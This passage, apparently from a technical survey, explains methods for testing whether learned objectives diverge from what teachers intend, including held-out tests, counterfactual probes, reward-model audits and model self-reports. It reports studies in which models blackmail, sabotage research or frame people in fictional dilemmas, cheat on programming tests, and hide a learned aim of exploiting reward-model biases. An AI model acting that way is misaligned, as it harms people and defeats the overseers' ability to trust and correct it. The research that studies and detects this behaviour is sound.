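The 53 tests include health and other subjects that the lessons also covered, so the researchers ran two stricter experiments. When the lessons covered only health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. When the lessons left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests. One of the tests outside health used programming problems that are impossible to solve honestly, so a model can pass the checks, a likely proxy for solving the problem honestly, only by cheating. On a scale where higher is better, the health-trained model scored 0.400 and the comparison model 0.136. The lessons in honest medical advice evidently carried over to programming, though far from completely.

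A good result on a distinguishing test is much weaker evidence when the lessons resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with models that misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the example answers also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, and to about 1% with more such examples.

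The researchers then tried lessons quite unlike the test, with a user facing a dilemma and the model giving thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these lessons (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples close to the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in a broader automated audit, whereas training close to the test had not reduced misbehaviour on held-out audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of relying on a test that resembles the lessons. After training on artificial dilemmas, it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

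Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, yet in the best case the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. An earlier experiment with documents had worked much less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compares three copies of a small model. One was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the right action, another on the same number in which they choose the wrong one, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

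On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies came out in the expected order. In conversations, reading either set of documents generally led to behaviour as good as or better than reading none, and on most tests it hardly mattered which set a copy had read. When the copies acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. They matched each other on science questions and programming, so a difference in skill did not hide the effect. If the researchers had used only the questions closest to the documents, they would have concluded that the lessons had worked.

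The two companies' results do not contradict each other, because the companies used different documents, models and later training. Nobody has yet isolated which of these differences mattered. But the results show that researchers have to measure a lesson's transfer at several distances from the training data.

Some teachers want a model to follow any set of principles it is given. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to draft an answer, criticise it against the given principles and revise it. Training used 125 principles, and the test used 16 others. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, a language model judged the trained models' answers better than those of models that only had the principles in their instructions. The trained models also did better in medicine and finance, which were absent from training.

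The 16 test principles were drawn at random from the same collection as the 125, so they are mostly similar to them. The medical and financial tests are more demanding, but a language model judged the results, just as one had judged the revisions during training. A learner that had only picked up what such judges like would probably do well both in training and on these tests. Bell and colleagues checked their judge against people's opinions and left out legal questions because they had trouble validating it there. They also acknowledge that there is no verifiable right answer to how well a response follows a principle. A stronger test would include cases where the most principled-sounding answer doesn't follow the principle.

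### Guessing the proxy in advance

An experimenter normally has to suspect a particular proxy before building a distinguishing task, and proxies are hard to guess. In a third game from the 2021 paper, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to have learned the colour rather than the shape.

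More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape in a maze, or to find one and then, in a second stage of training, another. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an experimenter who relied on the earlier result to guess the proxy would often have been wrong. Looking only at the most recent stage of training would not have been enough either, because preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that played no part in the second.

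Brown and Young avoided having to guess a single proxy by testing every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recording which object it reached first. They then gave each object a score for how strongly the agent preferred it. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. The method takes 27,600 trials per agent, which is feasible in simulation but not with a real robot arm. It also measures preferences only for the features that the experimenters chose to vary, which here were colour and shape.

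Another approach is to search for situations in which the learner does badly by the intended objective, whatever the reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this during training, using a program that repeatedly found levels where the agent's regret was high and trained the agent on them. The search doesn't require specifying the proxy, because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner. In the corner game, all versions of this method still produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. An experimenter could run the same search after teaching, by rearranging the table in a simulator and keeping the scenes with the highest regret.

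The search program can find a kind of level that never occurs among the existing ones only if it also edits levels and its edits can move the cheese. It also needs a measure of how well the best policy would do. When it had to estimate this from the agent's own past results in the keys game, the most flexible search method did worse than ordinary training.

A language model can suggest proxies too. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of a maze task and examples of an agent's behaviour, then asked how the training might fail. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location. Researchers had published this example two years earlier, so it may have been in the model's training data. A fairer test would use a new task with a hidden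 confound.

If the learner's policy is simple enough to read, the experimenter may not need test cases. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about its surroundings. The goal was in the top right corner in every training level, and the lava's position didn't vary either. A reader can see from the tree whether the agent uses the goal's position. Most taught robots and all large language models have policies far too complicated to read this way.

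### Cases the teacher never considered

A distinguishing task works only if the teacher's objective determines what the learner should do. That can be doubtful, as it was for the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line. Its designers had rewarded it for reaching yellow diagonal lines, and neither option was one. The paper calls the choice a misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". If the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same choice would have been correct.

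A teacher's intention does settle some new cases. Somebody who wants a cup kept away from laptops also wants it kept away from a laptop in a new position, even if they never pictured it there. Few people would say that Anthropic had to consider the blackmail scenario before it could object to blackmail. But if a paperback replaces the laptop, the teacher may have no view. The teacher may also have no view on the conflicts between values that Liu and colleagues used, because somebody can sincerely teach two values without deciding which should take priority.

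An experimenter can sort the cases into settled and open by asking the teacher about each one before the learner acts, and accepting "I don't mind" and "I don't know" as answers. The experimenter can also give several people the same description of the objective. If they disagree about a case, the description probably does not settle it. Only settled cases should count towards a finding of divergence. If 12 of 20 new situations are settled and the learner fails in three of those 12, its failure rate is 25%. Counting the eight open cases as passes would lower the rate to 15%.

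This sorting is especially important for cases found by searching for high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the true reward reliably distinguishes levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations like these. High regret there may mean that the robot learned the wrong objective, or that the experimenter wrote down the teacher's objective incorrectly. The teacher should therefore judge these situations afresh, without seeing what the learner did.

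## Counterfactual probes and short alignment tests

A held-out task usually differs from the lessons in several ways. If a robot carries a cup over a laptop in a new kitchen, the cause could be the laptop's position, the unfamiliar table or the light. To narrow down the cause, an experimenter can use a counterfactual probe, which is a pair of situations that differ in only one aspect, such as where the laptop stands. The experimenter then compares the change in the learner's choice to the change the teacher wants.

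### One change at a time

Suppose a blue cloth happened to lie under the short path in every lesson. The robot may have learned to take the shortest path or to follow the cloth, and its success doesn't show which. If the experimenter moves only the cloth, placing it under the detour, the robot will switch paths if it learned to follow the cloth but not if it learned to take the shortest path. Moving only the laptop similarly tests whether the laptop's position affects the robot's choice of path.

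| Teacher wants the choice to change | Learner's choice changes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The learner responds to this aspect |
| Yes | No | The learner ignores this aspect or gives it too little weight |
| No | Yes | The learner relies on something that merely accompanied success |
| No | No | No sign of divergence for this aspect |

A learner can care about an aspect and still make the same choice when that aspect changes. For example, the robot with weights (1, 0.3) keeps to the short path when the laptop moves onto it, although its reward for that path falls by 0.3. If the experimenter can read the robot's reward function, they can compare this drop with the teacher's drop of 1. Otherwise, they can vary the length of the detour to find where the robot switches. This robot takes the detour when it is shorter than 1.3, while the teacher would take it when it is shorter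 than 2.0.

The teacher also has to decide which changes should matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) presents about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information, and labels each pair by whether that information should change the response. For example, a user's age may matter to a question about medication but not to one about a spreadsheet. A test that counted every reaction to age as a fault would penalise medical advice that correctly took age into account.

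### High learned reward, low true reward

Features that merely accompany success have misled real learning algorithms. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, a simulated teacher gave 52,326 preferences between trajectories. The learned reward functions predicted 93% to 98% of held-out preferences correctly. The researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both by both rewards.

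| Task | Policy trained on | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

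In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the good policy did, but far less of the true reward. The learned reward therefore favoured the bad behaviour, so poor training of the policy cannot explain the failures.

In most of the feeding robot's training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it towards the back of the patient's head also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward depended on that direction instead of the distance, and was highest when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A probe could have exposed this by comparing the rewards for a spoon five centimetres in front of the mouth and one five centimetres behind it, which would be equal if the reward depended on distance.

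Tien and colleagues diagnosed the errors with saliency maps, which are tiny counterfactual probes that show how much the learned reward changes when one input changes very slightly. In the reaching task, the learned reward rose slightly with the speed of the arm's joints, because fast movement and success were weakly correlated in the training data. The arm could spin so fast that spinning earned more reward than reaching the target. For example, a bonus of 0.01 per unit of speed would add only 0.05 points at a speed of 5, but a full point at 100. Probes therefore have to cover the range of values the learner could reach, which may be much wider than the range in the training data.

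In further experiments, removing distractor features (inputs with no bearing on the true reward) drastically improved the reaching robot. It did not help the feeding robot, because the input that robot misused, the spoon's position, was relevant to the reward. Removing irrelevant inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will use the relevant ones correctly.

Errors in the simulated teacher's preferences also made the policies much worse, although accuracy on held-out preferences stayed high. With two kinds of imperfect teacher, that accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect one. The EPIC distance showed the same pattern as in the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues. On moves from the training data, the rewards learned from imperfect teachers were closer to the true reward than those learned from a perfect teacher, but they were farther from it on moves the trained policies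 made.

In another experiment, the researchers hid the food on the spoon from the learner. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward function could take the food into account. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The robot therefore needed to see the food to learn what the teacher wanted, even though it could feed the patient without seeing it.

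These experiments used simulated teachers and small neural networks, but later work found similar confusion in tasks built to contain a known proxy. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had an agent carry a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops, so calm water is a sign of success in trips that end at the goal. In another task, the agent had to fetch keys, most of which were yellow in training.

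The standard method of learning from preferences learned the intended goal in some of the five runs per task and the proxy in others. On a task with lava, it scored 8.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.8. A new method that asks for more informative comparisons and sorts all the trajectories into one ranking scored 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. With so few runs, the evidence that the new method is better is weak. But because runs vary, one robot passing a probe is little evidence that another robot given the same lessons would pass, so the experimenter has to probe the robot that people will use.

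### Changing one attribute of a text

In a simulator, a tester can move a laptop without changing the table. Changing one feature of a text without changing others is harder. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal counterfactual texts as intractable and uses approximate rewrites by a language model instead. Comparing unedited texts would be worse, because their features can be correlated. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negative reviews for being negative.

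Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show that rewriting can introduce the same kind of error, and how to correct it. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured whether a reward model cared about the first letter, which it had no reason to do. One misspelled review scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The initial vowel therefore seemed to cost two points. When the language model rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, which is no effect:

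effect of an attribute = average of (reward of the rewrite with it − reward of the rewrite without it)

The language model has rewritten both texts in each comparison, so its unintended changes cancel out if they are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the attribute. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than simple averages suggested. Part of the well-known bias towards long answers may therefore come from how people measured it. For some attributes, *BiasReducer* (2026) instead subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite.

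An experimenter needs people's choices on the same pairs to know whether a model's reaction is a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to make answers longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute. The reward models preferred list-like answers 89.5% of the time, but people liked them too, so the models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of these pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and in 39.4% across all attributes and models.

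Average preferences can hide such disagreements. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, yet their choices differed from people's on roughly 40% of the pairs. A model and a group of people can each choose the flattering answer in half the pairs without choosing it in the same half. The experimenter therefore has to compare choices pair by pair.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied how training changes what a reward model rewards. It compared a public reward model trained on 160,800 pairs of conversations with an earlier version that had not been trained on them. In each pair, people had chosen one conversation as more helpful or less harmful. A language model labelled the conversations for 19 features, including the two intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. A regression then estimated each feature's "feature imprint", which is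 the number of points it adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

Although these changes were in the intended direction, the trained model still scored the rejected conversation higher in 26% of the pairs. This included 8% of all pairs that the earlier version had ranked correctly. Some of the human choices may have been mistaken. The labelling model agreed with people on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly.

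A feature imprint can still be misleading if the labels omit an important feature. Revel and colleagues therefore used a language model to change the style of a random 1% of the pairs while preserving their meaning. On pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, the reward model agreed with people 71% of the time, compared with 74% before rewriting. Only the positivity of the tone had a significant effect. The odds that a correct ranking became wrong were 1.13 times as high when the chosen text became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected one became more positive. (For the second figure, the paper's text refers to the chosen entry, but its notation refers to the rejected one.) The reward model thus seems to score text slightly higher for a positive tone, even when the meaning is the same.

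All these tests require somebody to name the attribute first. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to suggest why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each suggestion by adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Depending on the reward model, GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, and the trained explainers' suggestions passed 38% to 48% of the time. Some suggestions may have failed because the edits were clumsy, but a plausible explanation of a reward clearly needs to be tested. An explanation that passes shows only what the reward model favours, and the teacher still has to judge whether the model should favour it.

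### Showing teachers the change that matters

Counterfactuals can also help teachers find out why a robot failed. In an example from Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, a robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs, but crashes when its new owner asks for a glass one. Their method has four steps:

1. The user watches the failure and demonstrates the right behaviour.
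2. A program edits the scene, for example by changing an object's colour or removing it, and looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the user did. Here, it changes the glass mug into a ceramic one.
3. The user sees the result and says whether the edited aspect should matter.
4. If it shouldn't, the program makes copies of the demonstration in which that aspect varies, and the robot learns from them to ignore it.

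The third step is necessary because the same edit can mean different things to different people. Someone who wants any mug would say the material is irrelevant, while someone who thinks of the glass object as a cup would say it matters.

In a pilot study without counterfactuals, none of five participants identified the relevant aspects better than chance. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 answers about simulated navigation and object-moving tasks. They identified the cause of the failure significantly more often after seeing the counterfactual than after watching the failure alone (p < 0.001 in each of three environments). Participants saw the failure first, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. When the assigned goal depended on the edited aspect, as in "go to the blue object", they recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21%, they would have taught the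 robot to ignore something their goal required.

The method works only if the program has a list of aspects to vary and can edit the scene realistically. It is also better at finding aspects the robot wrongly reacts to than aspects it wrongly ignores. A robot with weights (1, 0) takes the short path wherever the laptop is, so no edit to the laptop makes it take the detour the user demonstrated. To find this fault, the experimenter has to start from what the teacher cares about and check whether the robot reacts to it.

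Peng and colleagues' method also starts only after the user has noticed a failure. In *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, Saisubramanian (2024) argues for checking the reward while the robot is still learning, since a check at the end leaves little room for correction. She describes a method in which the learner explains its current estimate of the reward, a person evaluates the explanations, and the learner updates the estimate.

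### How a few questions can test an objective

Probing one aspect at a time can take many trials, and random tests may need hundreds to find a rare disagreement. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues looked for the shortest set of questions that can show whether a robot's objective matches a person's. They compare it to a driving test, because the same questions should work for any robot. A robot is exactly aligned in a given environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. It is approximately aligned if its regret never exceeds a chosen limit from any starting state.

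A few questions can be enough if the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks an option that is best by its own reward function, and if that function is a weighted sum of features the person also uses. Each choice between two trajectories then gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. With two features, each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane. Each answer rules out the points on one side of a straight line through the origin, so two answers leave a wedge. With more features, flat surfaces replace the lines. The experimenter can drop the many questions whose lines don't narrow the wedge further.

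For the cup, two questions are enough to confine the weights to a narrow wedge. The experimenter offers the robot the short path beside the laptop, with length 1.0 and nearness 1, against a detour of length 1.7, and then against a detour of length 2.3. The teacher's weights are (1, 1), so the short path costs 2.0. The teacher prefers the first detour to the short path, and the short path to the second detour. A learner that gives the same answers must satisfy

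length weight + nearness weight > 1.7 × length weight

length weight + nearness weight < 2.3 × length weight

Its nearness weight is therefore between 0.7 and 1.3 times its length weight. The two inequalities also require a positive length weight, which rules out a robot that prefers longer paths.

| Learned weights | Cost of short path | Cost of detour 1.7 | Cost of detour 2.3 | Answers | Result |
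|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | Detour, short | Pass |
| (2, 2) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | Detour, short | Pass |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | Short, short | Fail |
| (1, 0.3) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | Short, short | Fail |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | Short, short | Fail |
| (0.3, 1) | 1.3 | 0.51 | 0.69 | Detour, detour | Fail |

The learners with weights (1, 0.5) and (0.3, 1) both took the correct path when the laptop was on the short path and the detour was 1.4 long. The new questions reveal the errors in their weights because the lengths are closer to the point where the teacher would switch paths. The first question detects learners that give the laptop too little weight, and the second detects learners that give it too much.

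Passing the test also limits regret. A learner that passes misjudges the relative weight of nearness by less than 0.3, so if nearness always lies between 0 and 1, its regret is below 0.3 in any choice of paths. For example, a learner with weights (1, 0.75) passes. If it is offered a detour of length 1.9, it takes the short path because it assigns that path a cost of 1.75. The short path's true cost is 2.0, so the regret is 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1. Testing with detours of length 1.9 and 2.1 would tighten the limit to 0.1, but the teacher would then have to choose between costs of 1.9 and 2.0, and people may make such close choices inconsistently.

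Brown and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a tester can efficiently verify exact alignment by querying the robot's weights, its rewards in individual situations, its estimates of future reward or its preferences between trajectories. One query is enough if it returns the weights. If each query returns the reward in one situation, the tester needs at most as many queries as there are features.

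The simplest experiment used a small island where a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each ordinary square and loses 50 for entering the water. Two questions were enough to test whether the robot preferred going to the goal over crossing more ordinary squares, and ordinary squares over water. In randomly generated grids, tests based on weights or preferences classified every robot correctly. Tests based only on which action a robot would take in selected squares were less reliable, though the best of these was nearly perfect.

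For tests in a driving simulator, the researchers first had to use the tester's preferences to infer the tester's objective. With a simulated tester, the best tests classified all the reward functions correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. A pilot study with human preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate. The mathematical guarantee is therefore weak evidence of how well a test will work when the tester's own objective is uncertain.

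Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester can verify approximate alignment across an unlimited family of environments using just two specially constructed ones. The environments may differ in how actions work but must share situations and a reward function. However, the tester has to see the robot's complete policy in both test environments, which means seeing what it would do in every situation.

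### What breaks the guarantee

The two questions about the cup cover only length and the laptop. If the teacher also wants the cup kept away from people, with weights (1, 1, 1), a robot with weights (1, 1, 0) still answers both correctly as long as nobody is near the table. A third question could reveal the difference, but the tester would have to think of including people. Brown and colleagues point out that some robots can detect when their features don't explain a person's input and ask what is missing. This helps only if the person's input reflected the missing feature.

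The guarantee also fails if the robot isn't rational. An imitator may take the right path in both test situations and the wrong one in a third, because its choices don't all come from a single set of weights. If the tester can only watch actions and knows nothing about how the robot chooses them, no finite number of questions can establish exact alignment. A robot that picks its path at random passes the cup test one time in four. If the tester asks each question ten times, it still passes about once in a million attempts. Even a robot with suitable weights can fail later if its policy doesn't follow them.

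Unnatural edits can also produce misleading results. If an experimenter pastes a laptop into a camera image without a shadow, the robot may take the detour because the image is unlike anything in its training. A control can help distinguish this reaction from a learned avoidance of laptops. The experimenter pastes in an equally odd object that the teacher doesn't care about, such as a baking tray of the same size, and checks whether the robot still takes the detour.

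Finally, features can interact. Suppose the teacher cares about the robot's distance from the laptop only when the cup is full. With an empty cup, the short path is always right, so a robot that ignores laptops passes every such test. To find the fault, the experimenter has to test all four combinations of a full or empty cup and the laptop's two positions. With ten such yes-or-no aspects, there would be 1,024 combinations. The experimenter can turn a known interaction into a feature, such as "nearness to the laptop with a full cup", and the weighted sum can then represent the teacher's objective again.

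In Tien and colleagues' scratching task, a good scratch required touching the right spot, moving far enough from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The learner failed to pick up this combination even with more data, a larger network, no distractor features and perfect preferences. Its performance improved drastically when the researchers added one input that indicated whether a scratch had succeeded.

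## Asking the learner what it learned

A probe can reveal a fault only in an aspect that somebody thought to change. Asking the learner could be quicker, because whatever determines its choices is somewhere inside it. If the robot with weights (1, 0) reported that it gives laptops no weight, the teacher would know what to teach next without moving any laptops. But a learner's report can be wrong, as a teacher's interview answers can, so the experimenter has to check it against the learner's behavior.

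### Stating features and weights

A robot can report its objective by stating its features and weights, by showing examples of its behaviour, or by signalling what it expects the teacher to do next. A robot that uses a weighted sum can easily state its weights, but people may struggle to use them. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining reward functions. Giving people the reward information directly worked well with few features or many. However, people found reward functions with more features harder to understand and more demanding, and full or nearly full explanations were also associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, helped understanding more than any other approach except direct information, and were associated with a lower workload in complex settings. Sanneman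 found a similar trade-off between completeness and workload in experiments that also varied the number of robots and the number of tasks people had to do at once.

Two simplified reports of the same length can differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose a robot gives four zones of a table rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1, and its report averages them in pairs. Pairing the two good zones and the two bad ones gives averages of 0.9 and −0.9, with a mean squared error of 0.01. Pairing 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8 makes both averages 0, and the error is 0.82. The simplified maps in the grid experiment by Sanneman and colleagues included both accurate and inaccurate groupings, and people learned less from the less accurate maps. More detailed maps were associated with a higher workload on one grid (a correlation of 0.53), but the correlation of 0.23 on the other was not significant. A detailed report organised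 around the wrong features can therefore be tiring to read and still uninformative.

When the reward function is a neural network, the experimenter needs other displays. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested two of them on 124 people, using an agent that played a simple strategy game. One showed which parts of the screen the agent attended to, and the other showed what kinds of reward it predicted. Only the two together significantly improved people's mental models of the agent compared with a control group.

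A complete list of the robot's weights can also fail to reveal the problem. If the robot has no feature for laptops, the list will not mention them, and the teacher has to notice the omission.

### Showing examples

A robot can convey its objective through examples of its behaviour, without any numbers, but many examples are uninformative. A cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road, but when they have to merge next to another car, the cautious one brakes and the aggressive one speeds up. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses informative examples. It starts with many candidate sets of weights and a model of how an observer would judge them. It picks the situation in which the car's behaviour would most increase the observer's belief in the car's actual weights, and repeats this for up to ten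 examples. By the same reasoning, the robot with weights (1, 0) should show its teacher a trip over the laptop, because a robot with the teacher's weights would take the detour.

An observer who could compare trajectories perfectly would need only one example, since no other candidate objective would have produced exactly the same trajectory. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried several models of less exact observers, such as one who cannot tell similar-looking trajectories apart. After watching the examples, 161 participants saw six new traffic situations and picked which of four trajectories the car would take. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted in their favour if they were right and against them if wrong.

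Examples chosen for the best of these observer models led to better predictions than the single example (p = 0.025). This p-value is somewhat too low, because the researchers picked the best model after seeing the results. The chosen examples did not clearly beat eight random ones (p = 0.23), and the number of examples hardly mattered (r = 0.03).

Coverage mattered much more. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to expect it to always merge in front. They predicted the missing behaviour worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The number of helpful examples for each kind of situation correlated strongly with the prediction score (r = 0.83). When the algorithm added examples of every driving strategy, people did better than with random examples, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

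Accurate examples can mislead the teacher, depending on which ones the robot shows. Suppose a robot gives path length a weight of 1 and passing over a laptop a weight of 0.3. It takes the short path over the laptop when the detour has length 1.4, and a teacher who sees only that trip may conclude that the robot ignores laptops. The robot should also show that it would take a detour of length 1.2.

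### Signalling the next action

Both kinds of report interrupt the teaching. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the learner signalled during each demonstration what it expected the teacher to do. In the online version, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those on an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. When a teacher picked an object, the character moved towards the bin it predicted was correct, and then the teacher's choice of bin appeared.

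The researchers measured the gap between how well teachers thought the learner understood each rule and how well it actually did, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The signals narrowed this gap for both rules when the learner started without bias, and for the outer rule when the learner had no feature for shape and so could not learn that rule. In that second case, people gave more demonstrations before they realised it could not learn the rule. When the learner started out strongly favouring the nearest bin, the signals led teachers to show more objects from the outer ring, and the learner did better. Everybody taught without signals first and with signals second, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although participants had a practice task beforehand.

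A real PR2 robot signalled by looking at a bin, and the results depended on whether people understood the gaze. Only nine of 17 participants realised the gaze was related to what the robot believed about the sorting rule. Others thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding to acknowledge the lesson. The nine who understood chose more useful examples and taught the robot better, although their estimates improved for only one of the two rules. The others showed none of these benefits. Experimenters who use such signals should therefore explain them first.

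Explaining the robot's gaze would not be enough to reveal a proxy objective, because the robot signals only during the lessons, where the proxy leads to the right prediction.

### Language models that report their weights

A language model can answer questions about its objective in ordinary words, but its answers may not reflect what drives its choices. Researchers measure the accuracy of such answers by training a model to have a known objective and then asking the model to describe it. Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of, say, risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models could then describe the tendency with significant accuracy, although the examples never stated it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) builds on this experiment.

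Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They showed GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 50 of each decision-maker's choices but never the weights. They then had each model make 50 new choices per decision-maker and used these to estimate the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

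| Correlation with the weights the trained model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the lessons | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported by the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported after extra training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights had to be random because a model could have guessed ordinary preferences, such as a buyer liking high ceilings, from common sense. The original models, which could only guess this way, reported weights that were almost unrelated to the planted ones. No model made choices and reported weights in the same conversation, so none could work out its preferences by rereading its choices.

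A correlation of 0.5 is still too low to rely on for any single attribute. As a rough guide, if the used and reported weights both followed normal distributions centred on zero, the reported direction of a preference would be correct about two times in three at a correlation of 0.5, and a little over three times in four at 0.75. The best correlation researchers have found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

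The design distinguishes divergence, where the model uses different weights from those behind the lessons, from misreporting, where it reports different weights from those it uses. The extra training treated the weights behind the lessons as the correct answers for half the decision-makers, and the test covered the other half. This could have taught the models to repeat what they had been taught instead of reporting what they do, so Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences that the models had without any lessons. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had no lesson to repeat in this test, but common sense may have helped them, because these preferences were not random.

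Training on the choices may simply have given the models a tendency to state matching numbers, and Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. An experimenter can use an accurate report whether or not they do, but can't assume that reports about other kinds of objective will be equally accurate.

### Why planted objectives are the strongest check

Planting an objective is the strongest way to check any measure of divergence, including those that don't involve asking the learner. With an ordinary taught robot, nobody knows for certain what it learned, so if a questionnaire suggests no fault and a probe suggests one, the experimenter can't tell which is wrong. An experimenter who planted the fault knows the right answer. Someone who doesn't know it can then apply the measure, so that their expectations don't affect where they look or how they interpret a vague answer.

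A robotics laboratory could train ten arms to use the weights (1, 1) and ten to use (1, 0), then ask a colleague who doesn't know which is which to sort them using only the measure under test. The laboratory would need the sound arms to count false alarms. It would also have to confirm that each arm had acquired the planted weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did by estimating the weights from new choices.

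Researchers have run such blind tests on language models. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, a model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model blind identified its objective. But human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer.

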